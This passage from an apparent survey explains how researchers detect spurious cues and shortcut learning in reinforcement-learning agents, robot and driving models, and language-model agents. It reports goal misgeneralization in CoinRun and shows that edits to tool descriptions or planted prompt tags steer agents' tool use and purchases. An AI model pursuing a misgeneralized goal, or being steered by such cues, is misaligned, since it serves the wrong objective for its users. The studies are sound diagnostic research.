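| Alteration | PPO on normal game | Same agent on altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, normal game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
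| Pong: opponent frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

PPO does slightly better when it trains against the frozen opponent than when it trains on normal Pong, so difficulty can't explain the loss of almost 29 points. Unfamiliarity still could, since an agent that failed only because the situation was new would also do well after training on it.

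Several results together give strong evidence of a shortcut in Pong. The decision tree shows the rule explicitly, and two quite different alterations to the opponent both ruin the score. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agent receives and retrained it. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which confirms that the game doesn't require looking at the opponent. A more direct test would be to hold the ball still, shift the opponent's paddle by a few pixels and see whether the agent's paddle follows.

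### When a lower score has another explanation

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Agents trained on the normal game score zero in a version without the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, but so do agents trained on that safe version. The drop alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. Punching monkeys earns more points over a whole game than climbing does, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Removing the monkeys removes the only source of points the agents have learned to use. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their readable agent completed the level. The failure looks like the result of a badly chosen reward, since the agents were doing what the score rewarded.

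Changing the maze in Ms. Pac-Man also lowers scores sharply, and retraining restores them. But the walls determine which routes are possible, so a policy that depends on them isn't relying on a spurious variable. The policy has learned to navigate only one maze. People's average score also fell in the larger study, from 997 to 674, but it rose in the smaller one.

Freeway shows why one alteration is rarely enough to identify what a policy relies on. In the game, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, people's average doubled from 18 crossings to 36, while PPO's fell from 31 to about 8. But PPO made 39 crossings in a second version with stationary cars, which, judging by its label, parks them at the edge of the screen. IMPALA did the opposite, with 35 crossings in the first version and only 11 in the second. These results suggest that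 neither policy relies simply on the cars moving. Finding out what they do rely on would take more versions that vary the cars' positions and speeds separately.

Recolouring gives a cleaner comparison. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle and ball to knock out bricks, PPO scored 391 in the normal game and 413 when all the bricks were red. When the paddle and ball were red instead, it scored 4. The unfamiliar colour was evidently a problem only when it was on the objects that the policy has to track. PPO probably recognises those objects partly by their colour, which never varied in training. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends partly on the definition, since a ball's colour has no effect on how it bounces, but a policy that works from pixels has to recognise the ball somehow.

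The smallest change was in Space Invaders, where Blüml and colleagues moved the player's protective shields three pixels to the right. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, while the human players' score rose slightly, from 238 to 287. A human player might not notice the shift. So an analyst can't judge by eye whether a scene is familiar to a network, and has to compare each change with others of similar size.

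### Why saliency maps misled

Before anyone froze the opponent, researchers already had evidence from saliency maps about what Pong agents were using. A *saliency map*, or importance map, colours each part of an image by how much it matters to a network's output. Maps of the Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope if the agents understood the game.

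Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, describe one way to make such a map. They blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network on the original and the blurred frame, and compare the scores that it gives to the possible actions. If π(I) is the list of scores for the original frame and π(I′) the list for the blurred one, the patch's saliency is

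S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

or half the sum of the squared differences. Repeating this across the frame produces the map. Each blur is a small intervention, so the map does contain causal information about the network: it shows that removing detail in a certain place changes the output.

But the map doesn't show what the network uses that detail for. An agent might look at the opponent's paddle to aim the ball away from it, which is good play, or to guess where the ball is. Blurring the paddle would change the output in both cases, and the two maps could look the same. Freezing the opponent separates these cases, because the paddle still shows where the opponent is but no longer where the ball is.

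Greydanus and colleagues' own Pong agent beat its opponent in over 95% of games. As the ball approached, blurring almost any part of the frame except the agent's own paddle had little effect. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that exploits this predictable opponent. That may be right, but the agent also had an internal memory, and they blurred only the current frame. If the memory already contained the ball's path, blurring the ball would have had little effect even on an agent that relied on the ball.

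Saliency maps do reveal a shortcut when it is in a place that shouldn't matter. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. The two groups played equally well and looked alike in videos, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents were using the hints. They also showed videos of one agent from each group to 31 students. Without maps, 15 students thought the agent using the hints had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the other. With maps, the numbers were 8 and 18. The students could see that an agent shouldn't rely on dots at the top of the screen, but the misleading cue in Pong is an object that any good player would watch.

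In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. They found that only 3 of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. They then tested several such claims by changing the state of the game itself, so that the altered screens still obeyed the game's rules.

Saliency maps of Breakout agents often highlight the area around a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks that lets the ball bounce around behind it. A popular claim is that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. If an agent had a general idea of tunnels, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues moved or mirrored the bricks, the pattern changed, so the map's response depends on location. This doesn't quite refute the claim about aiming, because they measured the map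 and not where the agent sent the ball.

Their test in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, did measure performance. The saliency maps often gave the displayed score as much weight as the player's own character, even though the display has no influence on the game. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, by freezing it, counting it down, resetting it periodically or replacing it with random values. The agents earned less reward, usually because they died early, so their behaviour did depend on the displayed score. Amidar is deterministic, and the agents may have used the score to track how far along a memorised route they were.

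So the map correctly showed that the score mattered. But it stayed almost the same under all four changes, while the loss of reward varied greatly. The correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward was at most 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but shouldn't be used to confirm them. The hint-pixel results are compatible with this, because the researchers had planted the hint pixels themselves and knew what to look for.

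### CoinRun and the problem of accidental success

The best-known case of a policy that learned the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

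Langosco and colleagues count two kinds of failure separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its ability to play, as one might expect if the scene confused it. An agent that jumps over the enemies, misses the coin and reaches the end can still play but is pursuing the wrong goal, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. Unlike a score alone, this distinction helps determine whether an unfamiliar scene merely confused the agent. The grass-and-sand maze provided similar evidence, because the agent went confidently to the wrong end.

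Counting coins would have given a much more favourable impression. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. An agent that they trained further to seek the coin, after a person had picked the right goal from two candidates, reached 71.70%. On this measure, ignoring the coin and pursuing it therefore differed by only about 16 points.

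Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often an agent would touch a coin that it couldn't see. Their agents touched the real coin more often than this, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading right, or it might be heading for the wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so it was heading right. But the *critic*, a second output that PPO trains to predict future reward, gave its highest predictions when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have been wrong about the policy.

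Changing the training levels confirmed that the coin's fixed position was the cause. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. Randomisation helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner and learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

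In another of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which shows that the policy gave more weight to colour than to shape. Calling this a mistake requires knowing which feature the designers meant the agent to follow, and nothing in training had settled that.

In the group's last game, keys open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the test levels reversed that ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Its behaviour depended on the assumption that an extra key always lets it open another chest, which was true in every training level.

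### Road users that shouldn't matter

*CausalAgents* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to recorded traffic. It is a benchmark, built on driving data from the self-driving car company Waymo, for networks that forecast where road users will go next. A forecaster isn't a policy, but a car's planning software relies on its output. Human labellers marked every road user in the recorded scenes who could influence the driver. The researchers then deleted the others, such as cars parked across the street, and ran the forecasters again.

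A forecaster predicts several possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path. Deleting road users that supposedly had no influence changed this error in every model tested, by 25% to 38% depending on the model.

This shows that the forecasts depend on the deleted road users, but not that the networks had learned a particular false rule about them. A street with most of its parked cars missing is unusual, and a network could be reacting to that. Human labellers may also overlook a car that affects the driver indirectly by making another car slow down. One useful control is to delete only a few irrelevant road users, so that the scene still looks ordinary. Another is to delete the same number of relevant ones and compare the effects. If both deletions change the forecast by similar amounts, the network isn't distinguishing between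 road users that matter and those that don't.

Roelofs and colleagues also tried randomly removing irrelevant road users during training. Like moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, this breaks the coincidence in the data the network learns from.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. By 2025 the best models succeeded on these tasks more than 90% of the time. Two benchmarks from that year altered the tasks to find out what the high scores depended on.

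*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven things: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the noise in the images. Moderate changes to the camera or the starting position could reduce the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording had little effect. Further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether, so this result is not evidence that they understood paraphrases.

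*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and reports that models with over 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0% under its altered conditions. Models still made grasping movements when an irrelevant item had replaced the target object, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was replaced with garbled text.

A drop in performance after the camera moves is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the robot has to work out where things are from the image, and a policy trained from only one viewpoint may never have learned to do that from another. The results with garbled instructions are much stronger evidence. Nonsense is about as unfamiliar as an input can be, so a policy that relied on the instruction should have done worse. The policies behaved as before, so they were getting the task from something else,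 most likely the scene. If each arrangement of objects in training comes with only one task, a policy can identify the task from the arrangement alone.

An analyst can test directly whether a robot follows its instruction by keeping the scene fixed and changing only which object the instruction asks for. The robot should be able to carry out both requests, and both objects should be in view from the start. A robot that uses the instruction will reach for a different object each time, while one that relies only on the scene will make the same movement both times and get one request wrong. The two requests form a counterfactual pair with a known correct answer for each, and the test needs no unfamiliar images.

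*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces the problem to how researchers assemble large robot datasets. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, combines many smaller datasets recorded with different robots in different places. Each dataset has little variety and differs greatly from the others, so a camera angle or a tabletop can identify the dataset an episode came from, and with it the likely task. Adding another such dataset could strengthen this pattern, because the new recordings would bring their own background and tasks. The paper finds that policies rely less on such features when each dataset is more varied and the datasets overlap more, and that carefully chosen edits to existing recordings can help when collecting new data is impractical.

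## How can a spurious variable be found when nobody suspects it?

Déletang and colleagues warn that showing that a policy relies on a coincidence can be much easier than finding out which one. Their grass-and-sand maze has only a few things to vary, but a street or a kitchen has hundreds.

### The size of the search

Suppose an analyst lists 20 factors that could differ between training and use, each with two values, such as a lamp that is on or off. Changing one factor at a time takes 20 tests, changing each pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190, and trying every combination takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At one minute per test, the single changes would take 20 minutes, the pairs just over three hours and the full set about two years.

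Software engineers have the same problem when they look for the cause of a bug, and one of their solutions is *group testing*. The analyst changes ten factors at once, choosing changes that shouldn't alter the right action. If the policy acts as before, the analyst can set all ten aside, assuming that their effects don't cancel out. If it acts differently, the analyst splits the ten in half and tests again. This finds a single spurious factor among 20 in at most five tests. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) explains that finding D such factors among N takes about D × log₂N group tests, and that testing factors one at a time is better once D reaches N / log₂N, which means five spurious factors when there are 20 in total.

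Group testing can fail to isolate an interaction. If a policy fails only when two particular factors change together, changing all 20 factors will reveal the failure. But a random split into two groups of ten separates the pair 53% of the time, and then changing either group alone causes no failure. Several independent shortcuts are also a problem, because the policy still fails after the analyst corrects one of them. *DataExposer* (2021), which looks for properties of a dataset that make a system malfunction, found that group testing needed more interventions when there were several alternative causes, while the number of conditions that had to hold jointly had much less effect.

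The analyst can instead run a designed fraction of the combinations. Eight tests are enough to include every combination of settings for every pair among the 20 factors. In the first test, all the factors keep their normal values. Each factor then changes in four of the other seven tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so each factor can have a different set. Any two factors are both unchanged in the first test. Because their sets differ, at least one test changes the first factor but not the second, and at least one changes the second but not the first. Because two sets of four out of seven must overlap, at least one test changes both.

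Such a design is called a *covering array*. In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn gives an array of 13 tests that includes every combination of settings for any three of ten factors, whereas testing all combinations of the ten would take 1,024 tests. Kuhn also reports that with 34 factors, 33 tests cover every three-way combination and 85 cover every four-way combination.

How much this misses depends on how many factors a failure involves. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of the failures, two values together triggered another 30%, and almost 90% of the failures involved three values or fewer. Learned policies may not follow this pattern, because a neural network can combine all its inputs at every step.

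A designed fraction can miss some failures and leave the causes of others unclear. For example, three factors, A, B and C, could be covered by four tests: one that changes nothing, one that changes A and C, one that changes B and C, and one that changes A and B. These tests include every combination of settings for each pair of factors. But none changes all three factors, so a failure that requires all three changes would go unnoticed. And if the policy fails in both tests that change C, the cause could be C alone, or it could be that exactly one of A and B has changed. Only further tests can distinguish these explanations. In the 20-factor design, the tests after the first change more than 11 factors on average, so a policy might also fail simply because the scene looks so strange.

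All of these designs start from a list of factors. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches adaptively for conditions that make a robot arm fail, varies eight parameters named in advance, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses twelve environmental factors and more than 500 trials on real robots. A better search finds failures among the listed factors sooner, but it can't find a shortcut that involves a factor missing from the list.

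### Searching over the policy's inputs

A policy can show signs of relying on a shortcut before anyone has identified the variable. One sign is that giving a network more information makes it better at predicting the expert's actions but worse when it acts. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but drove about half as far (145 compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions. The recent path reveals the driver's previous actions, which are a good guide to the next action as long as the expert is driving.

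To find out which input is responsible, de Haan and colleagues search over subsets of the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to train a separate policy on each, so they train one network for all of them. At each training step, a random list of zeros and ones, called a *mask*, hides some of the inputs by setting them to zero. The network also receives the mask itself, so that it can distinguish a hidden input from one that is really zero. If X is the list of inputs and G the mask, the policy is

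π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, choosing a mask gives a policy that uses only the inputs the mask lets through. The search for the best mask then works as follows:

1. Draw a mask at random, favouring inputs with high weights. All weights start at zero.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the return.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from which inputs were visible, and use its coefficients as the new weights.
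4. Repeat, and at the end keep the inputs with positive weights.

Another version scores the masks using an expert's answers instead of the return. The expert says what to do in the situations where policies with different masks disagree most, and a mask scores higher the more closely its policy matches those answers.

In their preprint, de Haan and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the previous action to the inputs. In Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. In two simpler control tasks, the search found the correct inputs and needed only tens of episodes when it used returns. In Pong, they first trained another network to compress each image into 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion possible masks. They report that the imitator scored −4.0 with the previous action on the screen. After 1,000 episodes of searching, the chosen policy scored 11.6, close to the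 12.3 of an imitator that never saw the previous action.

The researchers then varied the inputs that the search had rejected and converted the results back into images. The ball and paddles stayed the same, but the number in the corner changed. The search had therefore found the planted variable, although nobody had specified where it was or what it looked like.

This works only if each input captures a separate aspect of the scene. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one control task, the score after a search using returns fell from −137 to −145, and after one using expert queries from −140 to −165. Expert queries didn't help in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

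The regression also gives each input a single weight. Two inputs that are useful only together can still get positive weights, because each helps on average. But if an input helps when a second input is visible and does harm when the second is hidden, the effects may cancel and leave the first input with a weight near zero.

The analyst must supply demonstrations and either an expert who can answer questions or an environment that gives rewards. The result is a better policy, which is only indirect evidence about the original one. If hiding an input raises the return, the analyst has good reason to vary that input and check whether the original policy's actions change.

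### Changing only the starting state

The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) only requires choosing the state in which each demonstration starts. It doesn't need rewards or an expert who answers questions. Choosing the starting state at random avoids the correlations that shared history creates between almost all variables later in an episode.

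One method compresses each image into a few features. For each feature, it searches for a state variable, such as the angle of a pole, whose starting value is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions. If there is no such variable, the method infers that the expert wasn't using the feature, and it hides that feature from the imitator.

The researchers tried this on CartPole, with a coloured square in the corner of the image that showed the previous action. The starting position and angle carried no information about the square's colour, so the test removed the colour. The resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. In a second task, with a two-jointed arm, the method also did much better than ordinary imitation, but not as well as training with the shortcut covered by hand. The researchers attribute this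 gap to features that the compression hadn't fully separated.

A proof shows that, with enough demonstrations, the test almost never hides a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert always reacts in the same way and responds only to features that reflect the underlying state. However, a feature that passes the test could still be a shortcut. If the pole cast a shadow, for example, both the shadow and the expert's actions would depend on the pole's angle, so the test would keep the shadow even if the expert never looked at it. The analyst also needs measurements of the true state, which may be hard to get outside a simulator.

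### Asking whether ignoring a feature would help

A single mask for a whole task can be too crude. For a car waiting at a red light, the movement of the car in front is a misleading cue, but the driver has to watch that car once the light turns green. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, therefore look for shortcuts in one state at a time. Their procedure tests a finished policy:

1. Find *critical states*, from which no single action leads to a state with a higher predicted return. These are typically moments when the agent is about to complete part of the task.
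2. Train a second policy with random masks, as de Haan and colleagues did, but by reinforcement learning.
3. In each critical state, change one feature, and keep the changes that produce an unusual state. In their experiments, this meant a state the agent had visited at most once in 100 episodes.
4. Run the original policy and the masked policies for a few steps from there. If the original fails and a masked policy does much better, flag the state.

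The comparison with masked policies controls for difficulty, as retraining on the altered Atari games does. If a change makes the goal unreachable, every masked policy will fail too, and the procedure won't flag the state.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the procedure on a taxi that has to take a passenger to a destination. They gave the taxi a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination, and scrambled the destination during training so that the taxi would rely on the description. The procedure found 16 critical states and flagged four, which were the four possible drop-offs. It flagged none after they trained a new policy to use the real destination. In a small traffic simulation, where the agent had learned to copy the car in front, the procedure flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the car in front ran a red light.

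These tests are easy because, in each, one of the feature subsets considered left out exactly the misleading feature. Gajcin and Dusparic considered only 4 of the 32 possible subsets for the taxi and 3 of the 64 for the traffic simulation. The analyst has to supply named features, the policy's predictions of future reward and a simulator that can start from an altered state. Gajcin and Dusparic also worked out by hand which parts of the environment were affected. The procedure could miss a shortcut that does harm outside the critical states, after more than a few steps, or only when two features change together.

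### Disturbing the actions

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, leave the policy's inputs alone and disturb its actions. They add a small random amount to each action before the simulator carries it out, and then record the total reward. From many such episodes they learn a causal model with only two variables, the reward Y and a single cause Z:

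Y = αZ + constant + noise

Z summarises the whole episode as a sum of contributions, one for the value of each state or action variable at each time step. The researchers fit the model so that it responds to disturbances much as the full simulation does. They can then plot the contributions to show which values, at which times, raise or lower the reward. A second plot shows which changes to the actions would have helped.

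They first applied this to policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy did better when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. This was surprising because the task is symmetrical and the starting positions were uniformly random. A simpler version of the method, which allowed only linear contributions, did not detect this bias. A second policy sometimes let the pendulum tip over the top and then had to swing it all the way around. The model correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would have prevented this.

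In a simulation of a robot playing table tennis, rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and low when the arm swung forward too early. The robot also had more trouble with balls that went towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket were consistent with this.

Nobody had to suspect these weaknesses beforehand, but the analyst does have to supply a simulator, a reward, a manageable set of variables and a lot of computation. Each analysis ran ten million episodes, 100 for each of 100,000 disturbances. For table tennis, this took about 3,400 processor-core hours, while training the policy had taken about ten hours on one processor.

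The model describes what affects the reward, which can differ from what the policy relies on. For instance, the pendulum's bias towards one direction is uneven skill and needn't involve a spurious variable. Disturbing the agent's actions can break a correlation that those actions create, such as a dashboard light coming on with the brakes, but not one built into the environment. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin stays next to the wall at the end however the agent jumps, so you couldn't tell from these episodes whether the agent was heading for the coin or the wall. Because Z is a sum of separate contributions, it also can't directly represent a variable that matters only when another has a certain value.

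### Fitting a graph to recorded behaviour

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses only recordings of a trained agent. An expert first chooses features that people can understand, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For each ordered pair of features, the software fits a statistical model that uses the current values of one feature, the supposed cause, and of all the rest to predict how the other will change. It then estimates the effect by comparing the predictions for two values of the supposed cause, with everything else held fixed. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, it draws an arrow from the supposed cause to the other feature.

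To test whether the graphs match the agents' behaviour, Zhang and colleagues predicted each action using only the features with arrows pointing to that action. They compared the results with two standard models that could use all the features.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | *CausalXRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
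| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The graphs predicted best in three of the four environments, and the software built each graph in half a second or less. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out a shortcut. When the pill and the floor always match, a graph with an arrow from the pill to the agent's turn predicts just as well as one with an arrow from the floor. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates that should match the policy's behaviour in the recorded episodes, not as a reconstruction of its internal reasoning.

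An arrow in the graph is causal only if the chosen features include everything that influences both of the variables it connects. The researchers added elapsed time as a feature because, without it, events that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could look like cause and effect. A variable that nobody suspects is likely to be missing from the expert's list, and the software cannot add it. The graphs are more useful for suggesting experiments. One graph implied that building more heavy units would reduce the enemy's heavy units, and the researchers simulated this and saw an enemy unit destroyed.

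### Working backwards from a failure

If a policy has already failed in a test, the training data may show why. *CUPID* (2025) uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a policy's later results. In one experiment, a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. The training demonstrations associated a white background with the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell.

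The method singled out the demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background. Rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. Nobody had to list the background as a factor, although a person would still have to notice what the selected demonstrations had in common. The tests also had to include a stacked book in front of a white background, or there would have been no failure to trace.

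## Which prompt cues do language-model agents act on?

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and software carries out some of what it writes as actions, such as a web search. Its prompt can include instructions, old messages, tool descriptions and retrieved documents, so there may be many possible cues. But an analyst can create a counterfactual pair in seconds by adding or removing one line of the prompt.

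A single pair proves little, because a language model may act differently on two runs of the same prompt. The analyst therefore compares rates over many runs or many tasks:

effect of the cue = P(action | task, cue) − P(action | task, no cue)

### A tag that triggers needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in an agent and measured it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, a web search tool and a Python interpreter, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where a search helps, and half were maths problems, where running code helps. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

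In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one tag to every factual question and none to the maths problems. One tag looked like an entry number in a web index, another was the word "reference", and another was an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. None of these tags affects whether a question needs a search. But during training, an agent that searched whenever it saw the tag would behave the same as one that searched for factual questions, so the researchers tested the agent on maths problems with the tag.

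| Tag used in training | Maths problems | Searches with / without tag | Accuracy with / without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | grade-school | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Web index | harder | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Reference | grade-school | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Reference | harder | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Answer format | grade-school | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
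| Answer format | harder | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |

The web-index tag raised the agent's search rate on grade-school problems by 39.2 percentage points. It raised the rate by only 0.1 points in the original model and by 1.4 points in a model trained on the same questions without tags. The agent therefore learned in training to associate the tag with searching.

An accuracy test would probably have missed this. Ordinary maths problems don't carry the tag, and the agent almost never searched on those. Even with the tag, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore count a tool choice as spurious if the cue makes it much more likely and the tool gives no advantage on the task, even if the answer is correct.

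The answer-format tag is an exception. Accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 11.8 points while searches rose by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches couldn't account for the whole drop even if every one had led to a wrong answer. The tag also changes what the agent has to write, which makes its effect harder to isolate than those of the other two cues.

### Why only some tags became shortcuts

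In the reverse experiment, the researchers put tags that suggest code, such as the opening line of a Python script, on the maths problems, then tested whether the tags triggered needless Python calls on factual questions. The effects were small. The largest was 5.2 points, for the script line, but the same line had a 4.1-point effect in a model trained without tags.

Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the maths. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Perhaps an agent can learn to associate a cue only with a tool it has learned to use well. But the code tags might also just be weaker cues, so the researchers put the code tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths problems. The table shows how much each kind of training changed needless tool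 use.

| Tagged training questions | Tag suits the tool | Tag suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy improved) | +7.7 to +39.2 points | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
| Maths (accuracy did not improve) | −0.3 to +5.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |

A strong shortcut formed only when the agent had improved at the task and the tag's meaning suited the tool. The evidence about meaning is fairly direct, because the top row compares different tags on the same questions. The evidence about competence is weaker, because it compares one task the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two also differ in subject and tool. A stronger test would be to train the agent for longer, until it improved at maths, and then test the code tags again. Each training run also used only one random seed.

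Weakening the shortcut took many exceptions in the training data. With the answer-format tag, the effect on the harder maths problems was 21.7 points when all the tagged training questions called for a search. It was still 11.7 points when 80% of them did, and it disappeared at 70%. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

Changing the reward also removed the effect. The agent received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, meaning one that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged a competent model could have answered the question without. Searches on tagged maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on those problems was higher than without the penalty. The judge only has to recognise a needless search, not the cue that prompted it, so the penalty could work against cues that nobody suspects. However,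 Yang and colleagues report this agent's results only for maths, so it is unclear whether it still searches when a factual question requires it.

### Cues that nobody planted

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested which cues commercial models act on when they shop for a user. Each agent saw a mock web page with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the products' positions, assigning badges at random and slightly changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because these varied independently, the researchers could estimate each cue's effect from the same runs.

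The estimates come from a standard model of choice. Each product has a score U, which is a sum of contributions from its position, badges, price and so on, and the agent picks product j with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

A badge that adds β to the score therefore multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its share to 24%. The same badge raises the share to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" badge lowers the share to between 8% and 9% with all three models.

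A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. According to the fitted model, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose one of eight identical products 4.5% of the time if that product were at the bottom right, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so an analyst would have to repeat this test after every update.

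These cues aren't necessarily shortcuts, since in a real shop a badge or a high rank may be decent evidence that buyers like a product. The experiment assigned them at random, so it measures how much weight the agent gives them but not whether that weight is justified. Tool descriptions are clearer examples of shortcuts. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, although its function hadn't changed.

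An analyst still has to think of the cue, but language models can now do some of this work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model reads another's responses to real prompts, picks out an unexpected behaviour and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. The thorough version makes roughly 10 to 15 edits and collects 30 new responses to each, costing about $2 per investigation.

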